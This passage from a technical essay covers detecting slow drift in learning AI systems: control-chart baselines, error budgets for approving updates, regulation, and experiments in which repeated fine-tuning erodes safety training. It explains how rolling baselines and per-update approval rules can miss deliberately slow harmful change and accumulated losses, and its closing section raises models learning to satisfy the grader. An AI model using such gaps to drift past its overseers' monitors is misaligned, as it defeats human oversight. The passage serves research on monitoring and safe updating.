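People who oversee a learning system often watch its prediction error instead. One statistical reason is that the formulas above assume independent measurements, but successive real measurements tend to be correlated. If each measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, the false-alarm interval of the example CUSUM falls from 141,000 steps to a few hundred. Engineers therefore often fit a forecasting model and chart its errors, which are independent if the model is right.

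But the forecasts adapt to the change that the chart is supposed to detect. *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts* (Dyer, Adams and Conerly, 2002) calls this "forecast recovery". In one of its models, each forecast puts 95% of its weight on the latest measurement and the rest on the original mean. When the mean jumps by one standard deviation, the expected forecast error is 1.00 standard deviations at the first step and 0.05 at every later step. A Shewhart chart then has one good chance to detect the jump. When the forecasts recover more slowly, charts that accumulate evidence over time have more evidence to use.

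The remaining 0.05 exists because that forecast still leans slightly on the original mean. A learner that only follows the data has no such anchor. Suppose a fast learner keeps an estimate m of the drifting mean and corrects it by a tenth of each error:

m ← m + 0.1 · (X − m)

At first, the mean pulls away from the estimate. The gap grows until a tenth of it equals one step of drift, and then it stays constant:

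lag = 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01

The average error is 0.01 at step 1,000, when the mean has moved by 1, and still 0.01 at step 10,000, when it has moved by 10. The average error therefore depends on how fast the mean is drifting, not on how far it has moved. It is also only about a hundredth of the noise in a single error. A better learner, with a gain of 0.2, would halve the average error and make the drift even harder to notice.

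The distance the estimate has moved is still recoverable. Each correction is a tenth of an error, so the sum of all errors since the start is ten times that distance. Anyone who saved the first estimate can instead subtract it from the current one. A display of recent average error omits this information, however carefully someone chooses the alarm limits.

### Rolling baselines

A rolling baseline has a similar lag. If the baseline is the mean of the last 200 measurements, those measurements are about 100 steps old on average, so the current mean exceeds the baseline by about 0.1. The gap reaches that size after 200 steps and then stops growing.

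For a Shewhart chart with limits at 3σ, a gap of 0.1σ shortens the average time between alarms from about 370 steps to about 353. Over 10,000 steps, the chart would raise on average 28 alarms with the drift and 27 without it. Nobody could distinguish that difference from chance, even though the mean has moved by 10σ.

A lasting jump also disappears from a control chart whose baseline is taken from the last w observations. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) prove this in a lemma in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. Suppose the measurements are independent and, from some moment on, all shift by the same amount. Starting w steps later, the probability of an alarm is exactly what it was before the shift, whatever the shift's size.

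The proof rests on the quantity that the chart compares with its limits:

(current value − average of the window) / standard deviation of the window

Once the window contains only shifted values, the shift cancels in the numerator and has no effect on the denominator, so adding 10 to every measurement leaves the result unchanged. With a window of 200, people have 200 steps to notice and record the alarm. After that, the shifted values become the chart's baseline.

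Replacing the Shewhart rule with a CUSUM doesn't solve this, because the loss happens in the baseline. As Helm and colleagues explain, a CUSUM on a rolling baseline keeps only the evidence it collected while the shift was entering the window. In the drift example, the constant gap of 0.1 is below the allowance of 0.5, so the sum doesn't tend to grow. A much smaller allowance might reveal the gap, but the gap would again show only the speed of the drift.

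### Fixed baselines also flag learning

Fixed baselines are much better at detecting drift, but relying on them alone is a problem when a system is supposed to learn. Such a system will move away from its starting point even when all goes well.

Helm and colleagues demonstrated this with five simulated agents built on the language model GPT-4o mini. Each agent had a searchable memory of questions and answers, and at every step it asked another agent five questions. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The correct answers to the other ten, such as "What is the weather today?", changed from time to time. The agents received different questions at the start, so they could learn most of the current answers only from each other.

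Agents that kept their first answer to a question soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, which was chance level. Agents that stored new answers and favored recent memories were much more accurate, although less consistent. Preventing the agents from changing their answers would therefore have avoided alarms on the charts but made the agents much less accurate.

To monitor the whole group, the researchers converted the agents' responses into numerical vectors, measured how much the group differed between each pair of times, and reduced the result to one number per step. They then tried both kinds of baseline on the agents that kept learning. The fixed chart took its limits from steps 100 to 300. The number soon drifted below those limits, and the chart raised repeated alarms although nothing had gone wrong. A rolling chart with a window of 200 steps adjusted as the agents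 changed and raised few alarms.

Helm and colleagues conclude that systems that learn need rolling baselines to keep false alarms tolerable, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The fixed chart correctly detected that the group had moved, and its alarms counted as false only because the researchers knew the movement was harmless. The chart also had to combine all 50 questions into one number, so the ten answers that should have changed affected the same measurement as the 40 that should not have.

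The results are less clear-cut for two reasons. The number on the chart comes from analyzing all time points together, including later ones that a live monitor wouldn't have. The lemma also assumes independent measurements with a stable distribution, and the group acknowledges that its simulation doesn't meet this condition. However, the cancellation in the formula doesn't depend on independence, so the main problem with rolling baselines remains.

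Helm and colleagues also prove that a rolling chart can miss harmful change if someone deliberately introduces it slowly enough. They conjecture that no monitor can tolerate all legitimate learning and still catch every such change.

### Several windows at once

One compromise is to use short and long windows together. A rolling average lags behind a drifting value by about half the window's length times the drift per step. At a drift of 0.001 per step, a 200-step window lags by 0.1, a 2,000-step window by 1, and a 20,000-step window by 10. The longer windows make the drift in the example easy to detect.

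But every set of windows has a longest one, and a slow enough drift will produce only a small lag even in that window. With a maximum of 2,000 steps, a drift of 0.0001 per step produces a lag of 0.1, the same as before. A baseline that averages everything since the start avoids this limit. It lags by half the total distance, so at a drift of 0.001 per step, the gap would be 5 after 10,000 steps and would keep growing. This is half the gap a fixed baseline would show, and like a fixed baseline, it also flags legitimate learning.

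Long windows also need long records, which a new system doesn't have. Each additional chart adds its own false alarms, so five charts that each average one false alarm every 141,000 steps could together raise one about every 28,000 steps.

### Anchored references

Another option is to use a rolling chart alongside a permanent reference, such as the first approved version of a model or its answers to a fixed set of questions. The rolling chart detects sudden trouble, while comparison with the permanent reference shows how far the system has changed in total. An alarm from this comparison prompts a review but need not stop the system.

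Such a reference has to be accurate. A baseline estimated from 200 measurements has a standard error of 0.07. If the baseline is too low by that amount, the interval between false alarms in the example CUSUM falls from 141,000 steps to about 40,000. With 10,000 measurements, a baseline that is one standard error too low reduces the interval only to about 118,000 steps. Any fault already present in the reference period becomes part of the reference, and Helm and colleagues warn that their method also has this weakness.

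After legitimate learning, the owner will want to move the anchor, but moving it often enough recreates the rolling baseline. If someone reset both the example CUSUM and its baseline every 200 steps, always to the exact current mean, the chart would more likely than not raise no alarm in all 10,000 steps. A reset should therefore start a new chart without deleting the old reference. Rules for approving one update at a time have a related problem, because each small loss is acceptable by itself.

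### Measuring the slow variable itself

So far, the monitor has had to infer the drift from noisy data, but sometimes it can read the slow variable directly, like reading a thermostat's dial instead of measuring the room's temperature. If that reduces the noise from 1 to 0.1, the same drift becomes 0.01 standard deviations per step. According to the table, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 would then detect it after about 62 steps instead of 275.

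An agent's prompts, stored memories and tool definitions are readable, and a program can list every change to them since a chosen date. The list doesn't show which changes matter, because one new sentence in a memory may affect behavior more than a thousand others. Weights are even less informative. Two versions of a model can differ slightly in billions of numbers, and the size of the difference doesn't show whether the model has become more willing to help with harmful requests.

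Helm and colleagues suggest that access to internal activations, reasoning traces, tool calls or writes to memory might reveal harmful drift earlier. They expect the conflict between tolerating learning and detecting drift to remain, but call this an open question. The expectation is reasonable, because a more precise measurement shows more clearly that something has changed, but not whether it should have. The closest researchers can come to measuring dispositions directly is to use a fixed set of test questions that they have checked against known changes. The calibrated instrument described earlier attempts to provide this.

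### Information about which changes are legitimate

Someone who knows in advance which behavior ought to change can avoid much of the conflict. In the agents' simulation, the monitor could have compared answers to the 40 permanent questions with a fixed baseline, because any lasting change in those answers would have been an error. For the other ten, it could have tracked accuracy against the current truth instead of similarity to old answers. Helm and colleagues recorded accuracy on each group of questions but used only the combined number in their charts.

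The same division is possible for a deployed model. Its knowledge of current events should change, but its rate of refusing requests for help with weapons should not, unless the developer has announced a new policy. If the developer also records the date of every change of model, prompt or tool, the analyst can compare behavior before and after each date instead of searching for an unknown moment of change. This comparison is useful for large updates, but the effect of a small one may again be too small to distinguish from noise.

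The conjecture of Helm and colleagues also seems weakest here. It is most convincing for a monitor that receives only the stream of measurements, because harmless and harmful drift can produce identical streams. A monitor that also has a reliable account of which changes are legitimate has more information for telling them apart, but that account is hard to obtain for behavior that nobody thought to list.

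### Monitoring deployed language models

Yao Xie, a co-author of both change-detection papers above, argues for applying these methods to language models in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026). Xie would analyze a whole history of interactions, in which earlier answers influence later prompts, instead of isolated questions and answers. Each interaction gets a score for a property such as accuracy, refusals or unsafe responses, and a sequential rule raises an alarm when the scores depart from their reference behavior.

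Under Xie's proposal, an alarm could lead to recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. Any earlier guarantee about the model's error rates may also have to lapse until someone re-establishes it under the new conditions. The proposal is an invited discussion article without experiments, and it presents monitoring mainly as a way to find abrupt shifts. It cites Helm and colleagues on why fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn, but it doesn't settle how to choose a baseline for slow change.

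A change in the scores may come from the users rather than the model. If people start asking harder questions, accuracy falls even though the weights are the same. Repeating a fixed set of questions rules out this cause.

In the earlier example, a model's refusal rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a week, or about 0.145 standard errors on a weekly test of 1,000 harmful requests. By interpolation in the table, a fixed-baseline CUSUM with k = 0.5 would raise an alarm after about 12 weeks, when the refusal rate had fallen by 1.2 points. Without drift, it would raise a false alarm on average once every 1,730 weeks, or 33 years. A rolling baseline of the last eight results would stay about 0.45 points above the current rate, however long the decline continued.

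One hundred such charts, each tracking a different disposition, would produce a false alarm about every 17 weeks, which a small team could still investigate. All of this assumes that the test and its grader stay the same.

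## Approving a long series of small updates

Control charts are used to detect drift after it has begun. Someone who controls a system's updates can also test each one before applying it and reject those that make the system worse. But a rule that works sensibly for single updates can still allow a long series of them to add up to a large loss.

### Two ways that errors add up

Most approval tests permit a small loss, because no test can prove two versions exactly equal and a slightly lower score may be acceptable in exchange for another benefit. Statisticians call this non-inferiority testing, and the permitted loss is the margin. Suppose a system scores 90 points on a safety test and the margin is one point. If its owner compares each version only with its predecessor, fifty updates can each lose a point and bring the score down to 40, even if every measurement is perfect and every approval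 follows the rule.

Noise adds a different kind of error, because a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of approving an update that loses exactly the margin. If a developer submits fifty such borderline updates and the tests are independent, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

Updates with smaller losses pass more often. If the measured difference has a standard error of 0.4 points, an update that truly lowers the score by half a point passes about 35% of the time. Out of fifty such updates, about 17 would pass, and the score would fall by almost nine points.

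Comparing every candidate with the original version prevents the score from falling more than one point below where it started, apart from measurement errors. But this rule doesn't protect later gains. If thirty updates raise the score from 60 to 90, the next one can drop it to 59 and still pass.

### An error budget

A fixed reference doesn't remove the errors that come from noise. For those, the owner can set a budget for the whole series. The probability of making any wrong approval is at most the sum of the error levels of all the tests, whether or not the tests are independent. One choice for the nth test is

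αₙ = 6 · 0.05 / (π²n²)

These levels never add up to more than 5%, however long the series runs, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The first test is run at the 3.0% level, the tenth at 0.03% and the fiftieth at 0.0012%.

Making the test stricter with each update also makes good updates more likely to fail. An improvement might be large enough to pass an ordinary one-sided 5% test 80% of the time. With the same amount of data and normally distributed noise, it would have a 73% chance of passing as the first update in the series, 17% as the tenth and 4% as the fiftieth. Restoring the 80% chance at the fiftieth test would take about four times as much data. An owner who knows that there will be exactly fifty tests can run each one at the 0.1% level, which gives the same improvement a 27% chance of passing each time.

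### Bio-creep in medical software

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update machine-learning medical software under a protocol agreed in advance. The proposal didn't specify the protocol, so Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared six possible policies. They were concerned about "bio-creep", a term from drug trials for how approved treatments can gradually get worse when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

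The simulated software diagnosed a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most five points worse on the other. This rule allows creep, because a series of acceptable updates can lower both measures. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Two such updates together lower both measures by 1.25 points.

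Two of the policies used error budgets and required each candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. One limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. The other also regained some of its budget whenever a version proved better than the previous benchmark. Approvals alone did not increase the budget, because a manufacturer could accumulate them by alternating between two versions.

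The table gives average sensitivity over 50 runs, in percent.

| Policy | Gradual decline, final | Rise and fall, final | Large gains, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | (useless) | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Compare with current version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Compare with original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Compare with all approved, fixed budget | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| Compare with all approved, renewable budget | 77.7 | 79.9 | 75.7 |
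| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |

Comparing each proposed update with the current version led to bio-creep when proposals gradually got worse, with a loss of about seven points after roughly nine approved updates. Comparing each proposal with the original version prevented that, but did poorly when proposals first improved and then alternately worsened and improved, because it kept approving versions that were worse than their predecessors but still better than the original.

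The budgeted policies did well in both cases, but they were slower to approve real improvements. When the developer retrained the software on a growing set of patient data, the fixed-budget policy averaged 82.5% sensitivity over the run, compared with 92.2% for approving every update. Both ended near 95%, so the drawback of the fixed budget was that patients waited longer for better software.

Feng and colleagues prove that the fixed-budget policy keeps to its limit in every window, assuming that the patient population stays constant and that each test is valid on its own. The limit doesn't cover the product's whole life, and over 200 steps the policy would permit two or three bad approvals. An infinitely long window would cover the whole life, but the budget would run down and never recover. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could instead do a full review every couple of years, with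 automatic approvals in between.

The assumption of a constant population matters. In a simulation where the ranking of versions changed over time, the fixed-budget policy ended at 63.3% sensitivity, while the original version would have scored 77.3%. All the data were artificial, so the study shows how approval policies can fail but not how often real devices deteriorate.

### Statistical Gödel machines

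In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget.

Let U be a version's average score on a fixed distribution of tasks. Before the kth test, the system fixes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the error level αₖ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

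- Whatever has happened so far, a candidate that doesn't improve U passes with probability at most αₖ.
- The error levels add up to at most δ on every possible run.

The probability of ever accepting an update that fails to improve U is then at most δ. The proof adds up the error levels, as in the budget above. If nothing else alters the system and U stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the score never falls. Unlike non-inferiority testing, the rule requires every update to improve U, so no permitted losses can accumulate.

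Wu and colleagues compared ordinary 5% tests with budgeted tests in simulations with 40 proposals per run. When the available gains were small, the ordinary tests accepted 1.30 useful updates per run, while the budgeted tests accepted only 0.32. The share of runs with at least one wrong acceptance fell from 3.95% to 0.15%, but almost all the avoided mistakes were updates that had no effect, so the budget prevented very little harm. A better test could recover only part of the lost improvements. Even the best possible test limited to 512 observations would accept an update with one particular small gain only 14.6% of the time if it were the tenth candidate.

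The paper also tests the method on an image classifier. The method accepted one update, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. It then rejected another that had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate set of images. Two decisions are too few to establish the error rate over a long series. The current version of the paper no longer counts several earlier learning results as certified improvements.

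The guarantee also holds only if the system cannot reach the evaluator, the confirmation data or the budget record. Gong and colleagues point out that revising an evaluator using outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots. The guarantee does not cover any disposition that U leaves out.

### Budgets for self-evolving agents

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a related gate into an agent that adapts at two speeds. The agent updates a small component that chooses strategies every round, and changes its prompts, tools and other parts of the harness less often. The gate was meant to check these slower changes, but Sengupta left it out of the live programming tests because it took too long to run. The results therefore don't show how well it would control drift.

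*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a guarantee on how much the final agent improves over the starting agent. Each approved update must have a positive guaranteed gain after subtracting possible losses on tasks the agent already handled. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β the final agent's total gain is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. This assumes that the tasks and scoring stay fixed. If the mix of tasks changes, the guarantee shrinks by the cumulative amount of that change.

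This caution creates a ceiling. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks, the rule allows an average change of four points on the others, and measurement error takes another two. The rule counts the whole allowance as a possible loss, so it can't approve any update once the agent's score reaches

1 − 0.95 · 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.942

An agent that scores 0.95 is already past that limit, even if better versions exist. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses can raise the limit, but confirming smaller and smaller gains can require more and more test data.

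Updates that are harmless on their own may also be dangerous in combination. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one update adds Bob to an authorized group and another gives that group access to an additional bank account. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. Across three benchmarks, the researchers found 43 pairs of updates that were unsafe only in combination, and 18 sets of three that were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe. On one benchmark, 22 of 157 eligible pairs failed, and on another, 19 of 1,243 did.

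Testing the complete new version helps only if the test happens to use the parts that interact. Even ten stored states in each of three components give 1,300 combinations to check. An error budget doesn't solve this problem, because it limits mistakes about the measured score and can't reveal an interaction that the test never triggers.

### Whether a self-modifying system can still learn

An update that improves performance on the available data can still make later learning less reliable. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the "utility-learning tension" in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. An agent chooses changes for their immediate benefit, but those changes may undermine the conditions that let it generalize from limited data.

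For example, an agent might classify points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens the best possible fit to the existing data, so an agent that rewards fit may keep raising it. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a family of predictors is. It is the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way, which is d + 1 for polynomials of degree d.

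The theorem covers all the predictors that an agent could reach by following its own rule for modifying itself. It assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution, an error measure that counts each answer as right or wrong, and changes to only one kind of component at a time. Under these conditions, the agent can learn reliably, with a sample size that works for every distribution, if and only if the combined family of reachable predictors has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the flexibility of each version separately isn't enough, because the union of many simple families can be very flexible.

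Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. Every new version must stay within a family whose capacity is capped in advance at K, and it must beat the current version on validation data by at least 2ε + τ. ε is a bound on the measurement error for every predictor in the family at once, and τ is the required real improvement. With high probability, every accepted update reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30% and the best achievable is 10%, a τ of one percentage point allows at most 20 updates.

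Because ε covers the whole family, the agent can reuse the same validation data without a shrinking error budget. But the margin can be very large. Ignoring constant factors, ε is about √(K/n) for n validation examples. With K = 100 and n = 10,000, ε is about ten points, so a candidate would have to score more than 20 points higher to pass.

The theorem is about worst-case guarantees. Large neural networks often generalize much better than such bounds suggest, so exceeding the cap doesn't mean learning will fail. The rule also assumes the agent can't alter the gates.

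### What regulation limits

The FDA's 2019 proposal developed into predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance on them in December 2024. In a plan, a manufacturer describes its intended changes and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application for each one. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the software must follow the described procedure and remain safe and effective by predefined measures. The plan therefore limits the kind and extent of changes, but it limits their number or speed only if the manufacturer includes such a limit. The manufacturer could also include a fixed reference version and an error budget.

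The guidance also asks for justified reference standards and for test data kept separate from development. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. The paper proposes independent clinical evaluation of any update such a judge selects.

The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count, even if the system keeps learning. The test limits the effect a change can have without a new assessment, but not the number or speed of changes. Because the definition refers to "a change", it is unclear how to treat fifty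 unplanned changes that meet the test only when combined.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would allow about four to six such steps a year. Like a minimum dwell time in control theory, the wait gives problems time to appear. Someone still has to look for them, so the proposal also includes outside testing and government power to block risky training.

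The wait alone doesn't limit the size of each step or the number of smaller updates. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, a company could release 288 versions in 60 days. If "much stronger" is measured against the immediate predecessor, a series of modest gains might never trigger the wait. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait would account for the accumulated gains.

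Rules tied to a model's release can also miss changes made afterwards. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that testing before release becomes less informative as more of a system's abilities come from its tools, the software around it and the computing power it uses to answer. They add that a model that keeps learning could accidentally lose its safety training, and they recommend monitoring after release. Outsiders can do little of this monitoring if a provider changes a model without announcing it.

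## Experiments on models trained repeatedly

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues first showed this in 2023, when they fine-tuned models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and found that the models became more willing to comply with them.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describe several later explanations. Qi's group found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model learns to open with a refusal while little else changes. Jiaming Ji and colleagues found that further training pulls a model back toward its original training text, which is far larger than the safety data. ShengYun Peng and colleagues described a "safety basin", within which random changes to the weights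 do no harm, with a sharp edge where safety collapses.

Over many rounds of training, a model's safety should fall quickly at first and then more slowly if there is an elastic pull, but hold steady and then collapse if the model is in a basin. Only experiments with several rounds can distinguish these patterns, and most studies have used one round.

### One round of further training

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting, in which learning a new task damages an old one. They trained LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, movie reviews or Python code. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model then answered unsafely.

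| Method | Attack success after mathematics, % | After reviews, % | After code, % | Mathematics problems solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 |

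EWC penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. LwF keeps the model's internal representation of the new data close to that of the safety-trained model. DER stores some old safety examples, here equal to 5% of the new data, along with the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next word. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the model for departing from those scores, which serve as a fixed baseline.

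Refresh learning also replays stored examples and had slightly lower attack rates, but it cut accuracy on movie reviews from 95.4% to 87.3%. DER kept 94.4%, and Alssum and colleagues consider it the best compromise. But when the mathematics data included some harmful examples, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A test made up only of harmful requests would not have detected these refusals.

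The experiments with harmful examples also produced a jump. When these made up 10% of the mathematics data, LwF and DER both kept the attack success rate below 3%. At 20%, the rate was 3.5% with DER but 55.6% with LwF, a failure that testing LwF only at 10% would not have revealed. LwF may have failed because it stores no safety examples and compares the model with an earlier version of itself only on the user's data.

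The mathematics score gives no hint of any of this. Ordinary fine-tuning had the best score in the table and the worst attack rate.

### Five domains in a row

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code, and later added finance and science. After each domain, they computed a safety score that averages refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias.

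| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the score fell by about 13, 17, 18, 11 and 8 points. The losses grew and then shrank, which matches neither a quick early fall nor a sudden collapse. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a floor, since even a badly eroded model refuses about 20% of harmful requests. If so, the losses shrank because the score had little room left to fall, not because the model had become more stable.

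The score measures more than refusals. Losing every refusal would lower the average by at most 33 points, so the 48 points lost over the first three domains must also reflect less truthfulness, more bias or both. The table doesn't rule out abrupt changes for particular kinds of request, because an average over so many questions could fall smoothly even if individual behaviors collapsed at different times.

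The order of the domains made little difference. The model scored between 40.5 and 44.9 after ordinary fine-tuning in all six orders of medicine, law and code. A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, dropped from a score of 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three domains.

SafeAnchor, the group's own method, looks for the directions of weight change that most affect the model's responses to safety prompts. It finds about eight per layer and removes most of each update's component in those directions. This step accounts for most of the improvement, raising the score after three domains from about 44 to 82.4. The directions change gradually as the model learns, so SafeAnchor estimates them again after each domain. Without these new estimates, the final score was 80.1 instead of 85.2.

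Even so, the score kept falling by about two points per domain. An approval rule that allowed each version to score up to three points less than the last would have passed all five updates, which together lowered the score by 9.8 points. If the decline continued at that rate, the score would be about 52 after 20 domains.

One possible reason for the slow decline is that SafeAnchor penalizes changes in the model's answers to safety prompts but compares each version with its immediate predecessor, so its baseline shifts every round. DER's stored scores would stay the same through any number of rounds. It is unknown whether DER would prevent the decline, because Guo and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison and Alssum and colleagues tested only one round.

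SafeAnchor's monitor uses a fixed baseline, the original model's refusal rate. After the model is trained on each domain, the monitor measures refusals on 200 harmful prompts and retrains the model on safety data if the rate is more than 5% below the baseline. With 200 prompts, a rate near 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Training on a typical domain lowers the rate by about the same amount, so the monitor can reliably detect only the damage accumulated over several domains.

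The system retrained the model in only three of 15 checks, and the paper doesn't make clear why. It gives the retraining trigger as 86.8 and reports that every retrained model recovered to above that level, yet the average final score was 85.2. The gap could arise because the monitor counts only refusals, while the final score also includes truthfulness and bias. But the paper uses the same starting value, 91.4, for both.

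Performance on the new domains rose from 38.2 to 62.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 61.4 with SafeAnchor. A developer who compared only these scores would have chosen ordinary fine-tuning, which cut the model's safety score by more than half.

### Which training examples do the damage

Bach and colleagues asked whether some harmless examples do more damage than others. They measured each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on it would change the weights. They then fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the highest-gradient examples, to 12.7% with random ones and to 5.8% with moderate-gradient ones.

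Most of the high-gradient examples, which weren't about dangerous subjects, had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. The model tended to write at length, and Bach and colleagues suggest that forcing such a change of style undoes part of the safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the movie-review task used by Alssum and colleagues also calls for very short answers and did far less damage than mathematics.

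Researchers also estimated the size of the safety basin by changing the weights at random and measuring how much safety remained. After training on moderate-gradient examples, the attack success rate was only 3.7 points higher than at the start, but the basin measure had fallen by 17%. Counting unsafe answers would have shown little change, although the model had moved closer to the edge of the basin. The measure requires safety tests in 100 random directions, so using it after every update would take a lot of compute.

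Limiting the size of the gradients hardly helped. In a test on Qwen, it reduced the attack success rate from 36.7% to 31.2% at best, while selecting moderate-gradient examples reduced it to 10.2%. This resembles the adaptive controllers that drifted in the wrong direction no matter how slowly they learned. But it isn't a clean test of smaller steps, because the group's optimizer rescales gradients anyway.

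The main experiment had four stages: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the stages.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, % | Moderate-gradient examples, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 10.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 6.0 |

For ordinary fine-tuning on LLaMA, the standard deviation was 22.5 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute to differences between stages. The rate therefore varied widely between stages, but the averages don't show whether it climbed steadily, jumped or recovered. Ordinary skills, though, can drop sharply in a single stage, as when Qwen3's mathematics accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.1% after training on the medical questions.

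The order of training seemed to matter, unlike in the SafeAnchor experiments. With randomly selected examples, LLaMA's average attack rate was 31.9% when mathematics came before medicine and 7.8% when it came after. Some of that difference may come from the averaging, because damage that occurs early is counted at more stages.

On LLaMA, average task accuracy was nearly the same with ordinary fine-tuning (46.5%) and with selected examples (46.4%), although one set of models had an attack rate more than twice as high as the other.

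### Putting the learning into the context

Another way to protect the weights is to train less information into them. Tiwari and colleagues' Fast-Slow Training method does this with two loops. In the fast loop, an optimizer rewrites the prompt using written feedback, such as an explanation of why an answer failed. In the slow loop, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights. A rule that matters only for one task can go into the prompt instead of the weights.

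On reasoning tasks, the method needed as little as a third of the training samples that reinforcement learning alone did, and reached a higher final score. The trained model also lost less of what it had learned before and stayed closer to the original, with up to 70% less KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models assign probabilities to the same text.

This is good evidence that repeated training doesn't have to change the weights as much as it usually does. But some of the change has moved into the prompt, which also affects behavior, so testing the trained model without its prompt would miss that part. People can read or delete the prompt, but agents that write their own memories add much more text to check.

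A small KL divergence from the original model doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model will keep refusing harmful requests. When Bach and colleagues penalized divergence from the safety-trained model during fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell only from 36.7% to 33.5% on Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 43.6% on LLaMA, and it rose slightly on Qwen3. A model can stay close to the original on most text and still change its answers to the few requests it should refuse. Tiwari and colleagues studied learning and forgetting on reasoning tasks, so their result doesn't show what happens to refusals.

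Repeated training can also reduce a model's ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, models trained with both loops learned a second task better than models trained only by updating their weights. When the tasks kept changing, models trained with reinforcement learning on the weights alone stalled, while those trained with both loops kept learning each new task.

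This problem appears only when the next task begins, so it would not have shown up in the reward on the first task. To find it earlier, a developer could train copies of successive versions on the same unfamiliar task and compare how fast they improve.

### A growing sensitivity to the grader

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model's good behavior depends on. During training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. One model may learn to do what its developers want, while another may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both models give the same answers and earn the same reward.

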